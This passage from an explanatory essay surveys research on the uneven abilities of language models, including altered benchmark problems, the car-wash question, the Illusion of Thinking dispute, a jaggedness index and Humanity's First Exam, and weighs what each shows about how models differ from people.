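They also concede that they tested no people, so they can't say how much their results distinguish models from people. They suspect that people are less sensitive to probability, because people can apply a general procedure to any version of a task. That seems likely for someone with pencil and paper, but it remains a guess. Testing it on people would require only some volunteers and a few hundred coded sentences.

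The objection applies more strongly to some of the results than others. If people and models both do worse when the answer is unlikely, a user who expects a human pattern would forecast roughly the right result, though perhaps too small a drop in accuracy. That expectation would not help with the shift ciphers, because nobody familiar with human learners would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail at a shift of 2.

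McCoy and colleagues therefore recommend working out a model's own weaknesses from its training before asking whether people share them. Researchers who want to know whether a model resembles a person usually give it a test made for people. There is often only one way to be right and many ways to be wrong, so a model that answers correctly will look human, and the test will mostly check for mistakes that people make. For example, no one designing a decoding test for people would think to vary how likely the answers were.

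### Letting the model run a program

Another objection is that current chatbots can write and run a short program. A program that shifts letters works equally well for every shift and every sentence, so a user of such a system might never encounter the effect. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks, but they did not measure the improvement.

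They take this as support for their approach, because one would expect a text predictor to do badly at these tasks and a program to do well. Their predictions concerned models that work through text alone. A system that hands the work to a program is a different system with different strengths, so the failure of one and the success of the other can both support their approach.

A separate reason to hand over long exact tasks is that a single slip can spoil the result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies such tasks, including following the state of a program through many changes. It reports that longer reasoning helps up to a certain depth and then makes accuracy worse, as errors in the individual steps build up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its slips, it will complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps only 37%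 of the time.

A model that can run code still has to recognise that the task calls for a program, write the right one, and copy the input into it exactly. Copying can go wrong when the text is unlikely. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which models that had to repeat a sentence containing a misprint often corrected it. If a model makes this kind of change while copying the input, even a correct program will compute the wrong answer.

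Many everyday tasks have no program that could do them. Suppose a property manager asks for a summary of a lease with an unusual clause that makes the landlord, not the tenant, pay for any damage to the floors. The summary has to state something that most leases do not, and a more familiar sentence says the opposite. By the Bayesian argument, a model should make more mistakes with this clause than with an ordinary one. The experiments with ciphers and word lists make that plausible, but they did not test documents like this, where the model has far more context to guide it.

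## Altered versions of familiar problems

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by keeping the sums the same and hiding the questioner, and researchers run much the same test on language models. They take a problem that models usually solve and change something a model might rely on instead of reasoning, while keeping the reasoning about as hard. Then they compare the scores.

If the score falls on the altered version, memory of that problem or of others like it probably contributed to the original score. There are three main kinds of alteration:

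| What changes | Familiar problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | Tom buys 3 bags of 12 apples. How many apples? | Priya buys 7 boxes of 16 lamps. How many lamps? |
| A rule | 27 + 62 in base 10 (answer: 89) | 27 + 62 in base 9 (answer: 100) |
| A fact that reverses the answer | Sam reads a wrong label on a closed bag. What does she think is inside? | The bag is transparent. What does she think is inside? |

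A model that has memorised particular questions fails when the surface details change. One that knows the usual procedure but can't adapt it fails when a rule changes, and one that recognises the type of story and gives the usual ending fails when a fact changes.

### New numbers and a useless clause

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers. Every version of a problem takes the same steps to solve. Models handled new names fairly well, but all of them did worse when the numbers changed.

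The researchers also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't change the count, but some models subtracted the five. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65%, depending on the model.

The study had no human control group, and the clause might mislead people too. School problems seldom contain irrelevant facts, so pupils learn to use every number they see. GSM8K is also an unreliable baseline, since Stanford HAI's *technical performance* chapter mentions a review that found 42% of the benchmark's questions invalid. A model that gives the expected answer to a faulty question may have memorised the answer or guessed the intended question.

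### Addition in base 9

In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of at ten, as it does in ordinary arithmetic. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, you start with 7 + 2, which makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so you do the same again, and the answer is 100. The ordinary answer, 89, isn't a valid number in base 9, which has no digit 9.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared how well language models did arithmetic and other tasks under the usual rules and under changed ones. It covered 11 tasks, and the models included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, with or without a chain of thought. In most cases they still did better than guessing, so they had some ability to work under the changed rules.

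Misreading the new rule explains little of GPT-4's drop in performance on such tasks. The researchers checked for misreading by asking a simpler question about the rule itself, and GPT-4 usually answered it correctly but still did much worse on the task.

Most adults would also make more mistakes in base 9, though anyone who understands carrying could get the right answer with pencil and paper. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. It resembles GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers and may likewise be smaller in reasoning models.

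### A bag that Sam can see through

Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Children pass the test if they say that Sam expects chocolate. The ability to keep track of what others believe and want is called theory of mind. Michal Kosinski gave variations on such stories to several language models and concluded that the best did about as well as nine-year-olds.

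The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of his versions, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave chocolate as her belief. Ullman argues that failures like this should outweigh a high average score. That makes sense here because the rule "people believe the label" gives the right answer in the standard stories, so only a story where it gives the wrong answer can show whether a model is using it.

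However, the failure may have less to do with reasoning about minds than it seems. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models went wrong. The models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that lacked only this inference would fail Ullman's story but might track characters' beliefs well in other stories.

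Comparable scores for 2026 models are hard to find for any of these three tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still draws on results from GPT-4, which matched people on standard false-belief tasks but sometimes failed reworded ones. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the altered problems have been public for at least two years and may be in its training data, so newer alterations would provide better evidence.

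### The car-wash question

People often ask whether a short trip is worth driving, and the usual answer is to walk. The car-wash question changes one fact, the purpose of the trip, and this reverses the answer. After the single run in which 42 of 53 models answered "walk", Wunderlich asked each model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
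| 7 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Wunderlich published the test for Opper, which sells ways of adding context to prompts and so had a commercial interest in finding failures. But the question is short and the data are public, so anyone can check the result.

Rapidata, another company, put the same question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models scored higher and 46 scored lower. (Wunderlich counts 48 lower, which doesn't match his scores.) Wunderlich had expected far more people to get it right, as most of us probably would. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, about as often as the people did.

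Some of the right answers were given for reasons unrelated to the car. In the first run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" with the argument that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. The next ten runs produced the same argument, but the answer was "walk" every time.

The text around the question also makes a large difference. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the model write down its task before it answers. The model chose to drive in 17 of 20 runs. In all 17 it had written that the task was to get the car there, while in the other three it had written that the task was to get the person there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the same method. When the method was only one part of a longer prompt, the model was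 right in 0 of 20 runs with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

### Measuring the pull of distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how far the distance drives the answer. They used seven downloadable models, for which they could read the exact probabilities, and scored each response as

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores, where a positive score favours walking, ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1).

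The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For a car wash the distance shouldn't matter, so the score should stay below zero throughout, on a flat line. None of the seven models produced a flat line. The car-wash curve had the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount:

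s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) + δ

Here δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. The purpose of the trip had some effect, but a short distance outweighed it. The six failing models switched to driving only once the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, but its curve also fell with distance. It simply had a weak preference for walking to begin with. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to bring it down to about −1.6, on the side of driving. (In Wunderlich's test, which let models write out their reasons, the same model was right once in ten.)

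A model could also pass the car-wash question by recommending the car for every trip. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one version a hidden constraint applies, and in the other it doesn't. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, removes the problem that the thing is too heavy to carry. They tested ten models, seven times on each question. The table gives the share of answers that chose the option the constraint would require:

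| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

A perfect model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 is the best of the ten in the first column but fourth on the difference between the columns, because it often allowed for a constraint that wasn't there. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the human raters on the difference, and only slightly.

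Models had the most trouble with constraints that required an object to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They noticed these constraints 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for the other kinds. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time.

The paired questions also cast doubt on changing the prompt as a remedy. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to list the conditions the goal depends on. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable improvement, and it was small. A prompt that makes a model state its task might push it towards always recommending driving, and the car-wash question alone can't show whether it does.

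Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on a broad set of 1,145 questions that contain an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling an electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions, and eight models avoided it in less than 30%. But the researchers selected questions that a strong model had failed, and rewrote those it had passed to hide the trap better, so the scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

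### Is the question ambiguous?

Some people blamed the question rather than the models. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports the complaint that the question leaves out necessary information, such as why the person is going to the car wash. Marina Danilevsky, an IBM researcher, says in the article that such challenges test whether a model can work out what the user intends, and that an intentionally unclear question will naturally get a poor answer.

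*The Car Wash Test*, a newsletter post, takes the opposite view. It relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume ordinary circumstances unless told otherwise. Here, that means assuming the car is with its owner and can be driven.

The human result gives the complaint some support. More than a quarter of people chose "walk", and some of them may have thought the question was whether such a short drive is worth the trouble. Others may have pressed a button without thinking, and a choice between two buttons isn't enough to distinguish these groups.

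The models' explanations fit the complaint less well. They were mostly that walking saves fuel, with no suggestion that the car might already be at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash. The effect of distance is also hard to reconcile with the view that models assumed the car was already there, because the user would then need a second car to drive the 3 kilometres.

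The paired questions are the best answer to the complaint about ambiguity, because Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five raters agreed on each answer. Models still missed constraints that the raters had found clear, so although ambiguity may explain part of the failure on the original question, it doesn't explain the weakness that question revealed.

Another defence, made by Chris Hay of IBM in the same article, is that the failing models were mostly small or had reasoning switched off. This is only partly right, because in Wunderlich's test the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right two times out of ten.

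### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A model may also fail an altered problem because of how the researchers run the test. The best-known argument about this began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models gradually larger versions of four puzzles. The rules stay the same as a puzzle grows, so someone with a general method should be able to solve the larger versions too.

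One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models handled small stacks well, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the stacks grew. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point. Giving them the algorithm didn't help.

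Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the test. The models had to list every move, which takes about ten tokens per move, and they could write at most about 64,000 tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have listed the moves for 15 disks within that limit. Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints them, and several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that some tests of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers had marked the models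 wrong for failing to solve it.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and, in a revised version, dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they noted that the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the limit, and that with eight disks they typically made their first mistake around move 40. The models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

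Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached their output limit. He suggests that they chose to cut their answers short, and cites one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move early in the list.

Occasional slips don't fully explain the pattern either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If it solved 97% of those puzzles and was equally likely to slip on every move, it got each move right about 99.9% of the time. At that rate, it would solve about 78% of the puzzles with eight disks. Almost all its attempts at that size were wrong, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

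Lawsen's program doesn't settle the matter, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may have memorized the solution. Shojaee and colleagues make this point about their puzzles in general. It seems the models could produce the method but could not carry it out reliably over many steps. Whether that is a failure to reason depends on how one defines reasoning. The failure matters either way to someone deciding whether to give a model a long, exact task without tools.

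The experiment is weaker evidence of how models differ from people, because the researchers tested no people. Few of us could dictate 255 correct moves without disks to look at, and nobody would conclude from this that we can't reason.

### Equal conditions

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines should separate competence from performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a child may fail a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the question's wording, and a model may fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on its output. It also lists instructions, practice trials and attention checks as help that people in experiments often get and models often don't. Lampinen's work on nested sentences showed how much such help can matter.

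Psychologists ask whether someone who passed a test really has the ability being tested, and also whether someone who failed might have it. Ullman's advice to give failures more weight than successes focuses more on the first question, as Millière and Rathkopf say research on language models generally does. It is good advice for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because the failures will affect them. It is less suited to finding out what a model can do, because a test-taker can fail despite having the ability, as a child might after mishearing the question.

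Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, asked both questions about the same models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, due to appear at NeurIPS 2026). They used 480 puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The models had to state the rule in words as well as produce the final grid.

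When the grids came as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles and people solved 73%. But for about 27% of o3's correct grids, the rule it gave was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. That rule fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

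When given the grids as pictures, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Its accuracy therefore overstated its ability to find the intended rules when the grids were numbers and understated it when they were pictures.

The comparison with people is still uneven. People saw only pictures, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have taken the same shortcuts with numbers. The researchers also had no human rules for wrong answers, and could not classify about 19% of the human rules for right answers. The models' rules also varied between runs. When a sample of the puzzles was run three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

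An altered problem can test whether a rule depends on colour codes, because such a rule should fail when the codes change. In preliminary experiments with two related benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, models showed signs of having adapted to the usual codes.

### What a drop in the score can establish

An altered problem can show that a model's original score overstated how widely it can use an ability. To show that the model differs from people, researchers also need to know how far people's scores drop on the same alteration. Take these invented results:

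| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| People, if the alteration is trivial for them | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| People, if it confuses them too | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

The model's scores are the same in both cases, but a user who expects a human pattern will be badly surprised in the first and will predict the drop in the second.

Some comparisons do include people. In letter-string puzzles, a solver might see "abc" change to "abd" and have to change "ijk" in the same way. GPT-3 reached human level on these, but Beger and colleagues cite later studies in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that made no difference to people. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest with new questions every year, is a less controlled example. Shojaee and colleagues note that people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the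 2024 one, while the models they tested scored lower, perhaps because the 2024 questions were in the models' training data.

A fair comparison also requires giving people and models the same instructions. The raters in Li and colleagues' study had written instructions and training, and could answer that it depends. The models got neither the training nor that option. The raters' answers also decided which questions stayed in the test, which makes their score look better. Rapidata's 10,000 participants had no such help, but they only had to press a button, while the models had to give a reason. Li and colleagues' comparison probably favours people and Rapidata's may favour the models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

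Finally, researchers need to ask the same question several times. GPT-5 was right about the car wash 70% of the time, so a single test could have made it look either competent or incompetent. Repeated runs show how reliable a model is on one question, but researchers still need to vary the questions, since a model may have an odd weakness with a particular wording.

Even a careful test becomes less useful once people start to discuss it. Danilevsky says the car-wash question no longer works because it spread on Reddit and models have since learned it. But a model that has only learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up would give the wrong advice to someone going there for a gift card.

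## How uneven model abilities are compared with human ones

Each altered problem reveals one gap. Comparing whole models, or one company's models over the years, requires a way to describe how much a model's overall pattern of abilities differs from a person's.

### One number for unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index. They work at Google DeepMind, and their index takes three steps. The first converts the model's score on each task into human standard deviations:

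z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The second step clips extreme values. If the limit is 3, a model that is 12 standard deviations above the human average counts as 3 above it, so a single superhuman feat can't swamp everything else. The third step takes the standard deviation of the clipped values:

J = √[ Σ(z − z̄)² / N ]

Here z̄ is the average of the clipped values and N is the number of tasks. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two values.

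Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two Google models and two tests. The first is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, on which human candidates averaged 6.24 out of 15 (standard deviation 3.5). The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles on which people averaged 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8 points).

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, out of 15 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
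| Mathematics, in human standard deviations | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Puzzles | 41% | 75% |
| Puzzles, in human standard deviations | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles, it is 1.02 below. The two scores are 3.01 standard deviations apart, and the index is half of that, about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, but its index is lower because it improved much more on the puzzles.

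An index of 0 means that a model has the same strong and weak subjects as people, even if it is worse than them overall. For example, a model that is one standard deviation below the human average on every task gets 0. The index therefore accounts for how hard people find each test, which correlations between benchmarks leave out.

The human average has an index of 0 by definition, but individuals vary around it. The one-factor model gives a rough estimate of how much. If two tests correlate at 0.56 among people, as in the vocabulary and arithmetic example, and scores follow a bell curve, individuals would have an average index of about 0.37. About one person in 19 would reach 0.91, and about one in 750 would reach 1.50. On these assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would be very strange in a person, and Gemini 3 Pro's would be unusual but not remarkable.

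### How far to trust the index

The index depends heavily on which tasks it includes. Suppose someone adds eight more mathematics tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above average on each. Its index falls from 1.50 to 0.90 although the model hasn't changed, and it now looks as even as its successor did on the original pair of tasks.

The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics candidates are a selected group, whom Morris and colleagues describe as experts, and most adults would score close to zero on that exam. Compared with the general public, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3.

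Clipping also hides how a very strong model's abilities compare with one another. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above the human average at drafting contracts, 9 above at translation and 20 above at chess. Clipping reduces all three values to 3, so the index is 0 and the model looks perfectly smooth. This does no harm if we only want to know where a model falls short of people.

Tests with a maximum score can have the opposite effect. A model that answered everything correctly on both example tests would be 2.50 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 1.57 above on the puzzles. Its index would be about 0.47, even though neither test showed a weakness.

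Morris and colleagues suggest three ways to make the choice of tasks less arbitrary. Evaluators could use the ten to twenty broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, though such a list might miss skills that models have and people don't. They could use practical skills, but one official list has 232 work activities and another has about 14,000 skills. Or they could choose tasks that people actually use models for, though these change with time and place. The two-task example only illustrates the arithmetic, and the paper leaves measuring real models to later research.

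They also offer a hypothesis about why the number would matter. A very jagged system might leave people plenty of work on the tasks it does badly, while a smooth one might have little effect on jobs until it became cheap enough to replace people, and then replace them quickly. This would be a reason to care about how uneven a model's abilities are, as well as their overall level.

An overall score can hide an uneven pattern of abilities. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models, the newest of them GPT-5, and 36 people 153 questions on metacognition (judging one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100, while engineers averaged 66.7, PhD students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7.

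The best model was about level with people overall. But the top model scores beat all three human groups on nine of the 13 abilities compared, while most models were clearly weaker than people in metacognition and self-awareness. The median model scored 57.9 and was ahead of people on only one ability. Some of these measures may not mean the same thing for models and people. For example, part of the metacognition score comes from a questionnaire about one's own habits of thought, and it's unclear what a model's answers reveal.

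### Right once and right every time

An average score also doesn't show whether a user can depend on a model. Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly each time. Researchers who want to know whether it can do the task at all use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Someone who plans to rely on it needs pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent,

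pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

At *p* = 0.97, pass@4 is about 0.999999 and pass^4 is about 0.89. The gap is much larger for a weaker model with *p* = 0.5, where pass@4 is 0.94 and pass^4 is 0.06.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of measure to questions that most people find easy. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

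Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no web search and could not run code. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, 16 correct answers in total.

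The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On whole families they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. When one success in four attempts was enough, the top five scored 100%, so they evidently could do these tasks but didn't succeed every time.

The fall from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than random errors would produce. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in a minority of families. The figures roughly fit a model that is always right on 86% of the families and right about 79% of the time on the others. A user who finds one failure can therefore expect more on similar questions, even if the model is dependable elsewhere.

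Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of the models' wrong answers as errors of visual perception. The two largest groups of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The exam's design explains part of the visual share, since 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, but models also got image prompts wrong at least about twice as often as text prompts.

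### What the exam leaves out

These results can't show how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. They tried each original question four times on each of five models from earlier in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and such a failure would look absurd. The selection was less biased against the newest models, which were not among the five.

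The comparison with people is also weaker than the exam's name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models scored. If a person's mistakes were random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would pass a whole family only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster too, so their true pass rate may be much higher, but single attempts can't measure it.

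The exam is good evidence that a model can do an easy task and still be unreliable at it, but weaker evidence that the leading models are less reliable than people at these tasks. To test the human-profile assumption, researchers would want raters who share the models' strengths, such as mathematicians. We would expect mathematicians to count coffee mugs about as well as anyone else, though they might make some mistakes when bored.

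### Easy questions and older models

In an earlier paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions ranging from easy to hard for people. They also found no level of difficulty at which the models were reliably correct.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) used 189 residents of the United States and United Kingdom, aged 19 to 78, to establish how hard its questions were. The questions covered arithmetic, rearranging letters, geography, science and reworking information.

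The models generally did better on questions that people found easier. But even the larger models still made mistakes on easy questions, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. The newer models also tended to give wrong answers to questions that older ones would have avoided.

By contrast, Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT 3.5's accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed with how difficult the questions were for humans. The range of difficulty may explain the difference, since a trend that is obvious across a wide range can disappear within a narrow one. In either case, a user would have been wrong to assume that a model able to answer hard questions would never miss an easy one.

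The models in that study are now several generations old, so their error rates don't show how often current models err. By late 2026, the leading models were getting nearly all of Humanity's First Exam right on a single attempt, even though it consisted of questions that models had failed. Because models now make fewer errors, people are also more tempted to stop checking their answers.

### Gaps that have narrowed

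Reading an analogue clock became a popular example of uneven ability in language models because schoolchildren can do it. On ClockBench, a 2025 test, people read about 89% of the clocks correctly and the best model read about 13%. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the best model read about half correctly, which is much better but would still be a poor result for a ten-year-old.

*BabyVision* (2026) tests more basic visual skills. Its 388 questions, of 22 kinds, cover tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can do with little or no help from language, such as telling images apart and recognising simple patterns. It reports that models are consistently weak at these tasks, and calls their abilities an "inverted profile of competence". The paper appeared in January 2026, so it tested older models than Humanity's First Exam did.

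Model performance has changed fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a test of small games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, and people can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.50%. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

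The September figure of 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same games with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the standard result to compare models, but the 37-point difference shows how much of a gap can depend on the harness.

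In March, these games would have looked like one of the largest gaps in any model's abilities, but by September most of that gap had closed. The implications for other tasks are less clear. A published benchmark gives developers a target, so a model might get better at reading clock faces without getting better at reading pressure gauges. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of its exam's 544 prompts private for this reason.

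It has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, to keep the exam difficult. A test updated this way will always contain failures, however rare they become, so a steady supply of new examples is not evidence that unevenness is constant. Measuring the trend would require giving successive models the same broad set of tasks and comparing them with the same people. Morris and colleagues expect models to remain jagged but accept that this could be a passing stage.

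### A model whose training data we know

It's hard to trace a gap in a commercial model's abilities to its cause without seeing the training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, the player puts fifteen numbered tiles in order on a four-by-four grid by sliding them into the one empty square.

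An ordinary program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a line of text. The first sixteen symbols give the starting board, the next symbols show which tile moves at each step, and a full stop marks the end. The model learned to predict the next symbol in these lines. It had the same general design as the models behind ChatGPT but was not trained on any human language.

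The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, nearly always with the same moves as the program. It can't have memorised them all, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from the solution, which he says a six-year-old could finish. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so a user couldn't have spotted the errors from its confidence.

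This is because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Every solution did pass through a board one move from the end, but by then the text contained only the original board and a long list of moves. The model had almost certainly never seen a nearly finished board written out at the start of a line. The two texts are very different inputs for the model, even though a person would regard them as the same position.

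The failure resembles GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers, but here uneven training data is the only likely cause, because the model had no reinforcement learning and no pictures to interpret. The uneven data was enough to produce a model that solves hard puzzles and fails the easiest ones. An easy way to test this explanation is to add lightly scrambled boards to the training data, which should make the failures disappear.

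Chatbots learn from far more varied text, in which easy versions of many tasks are common, so a lack of easy examples may explain fewer of the gaps in their abilities. The closest equivalent may be facts too obvious for anyone to write down, such as the need to bring the car to a car wash.

### Practice on answers a program can check

Karpathy attributes the peaks to a later stage of training, in which developers train models hardest on tasks where a program can check the answers. He lists three conditions for this training. The model must be able to restart a task, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic score for each. Programming usually meets all three. Writing a tactful letter to a tenant fails the third, since no program can reliably check whether the letter is tactful. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, also expects AI to be much better at tasks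 whose answers are easy to verify.

One of Karpathy's comparisons makes the unevenness look greater than it is in any single model, because it involves two different systems. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his contrast between OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, and its best paid coding model, which can work for an hour and reorganise a whole code base. Karpathy considers the free voice mode outdated. Some of the unevenness people see in "ChatGPT" is therefore a difference between products.

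Checkable rewards can't be the whole explanation, because models were already uneven in 2023, before most developers relied on this kind of training. Models can also be bad at tasks that are easy to check. Clock reading meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, for example, because a program can draw a clock showing any time and mark the model's answer. The explanation better accounts for which gaps developers can close once they decide to, and the rapid improvement on clocks is at least consistent with that.

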